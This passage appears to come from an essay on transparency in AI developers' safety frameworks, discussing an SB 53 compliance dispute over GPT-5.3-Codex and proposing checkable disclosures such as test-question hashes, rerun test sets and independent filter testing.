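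In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that its framework required at High cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only when a model with High cyber capability could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

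The Midas Project could make this allegation because OpenAI had published both the promise and the declared tier. OpenAI may have always intended the rule to be read its way, but outsiders had to rely on the text. A company that discovers an ambiguous rule should amend it before the release instead of explaining it afterwards.

### What stands in the way of checking

Developers have good reason to keep hazardous test questions and working exploits secret, but they can publish the number of attempts, the failures, the scoring rubric and the score that would trigger a tier. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic published a rubric and individual expert ratings without describing the weapons scenarios.

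A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its secret questions before testing. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The public could not recover the questions from the hash, but an auditor who later saw the questions could use it to confirm that the developer had not replaced the difficult ones.

Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for most of the gaps in these documents. A detailed account of a training method could help a competitor, but the date of a test or the name of a model snapshot would reveal almost nothing useful. Developers can usually also disclose how much time and computing power a model had during a test, so that readers can judge whether a determined attacker might have more.

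Updates are harder to handle because a company can't repeat months of expert work every time it changes a model. It could rerun a small fixed set of tests on the final version and publish any difference in results from the earlier snapshot. Anthropic did part of this when it ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final Mythos 5.1. A large difference would justify bringing the experts back before launch.

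Outsiders can't inspect a filter's detailed rules, and publishing them would help attackers find wording that gets through. A trusted testing body could keep a secret set of harmful and harmless requests and run them through the filter after every major change. The developer would publish the test date and the share of each kind that the filter blocked. For the August change to Fable 5, readers would then have had an independent figure for the share of dangerous requests the looser filter still blocked.
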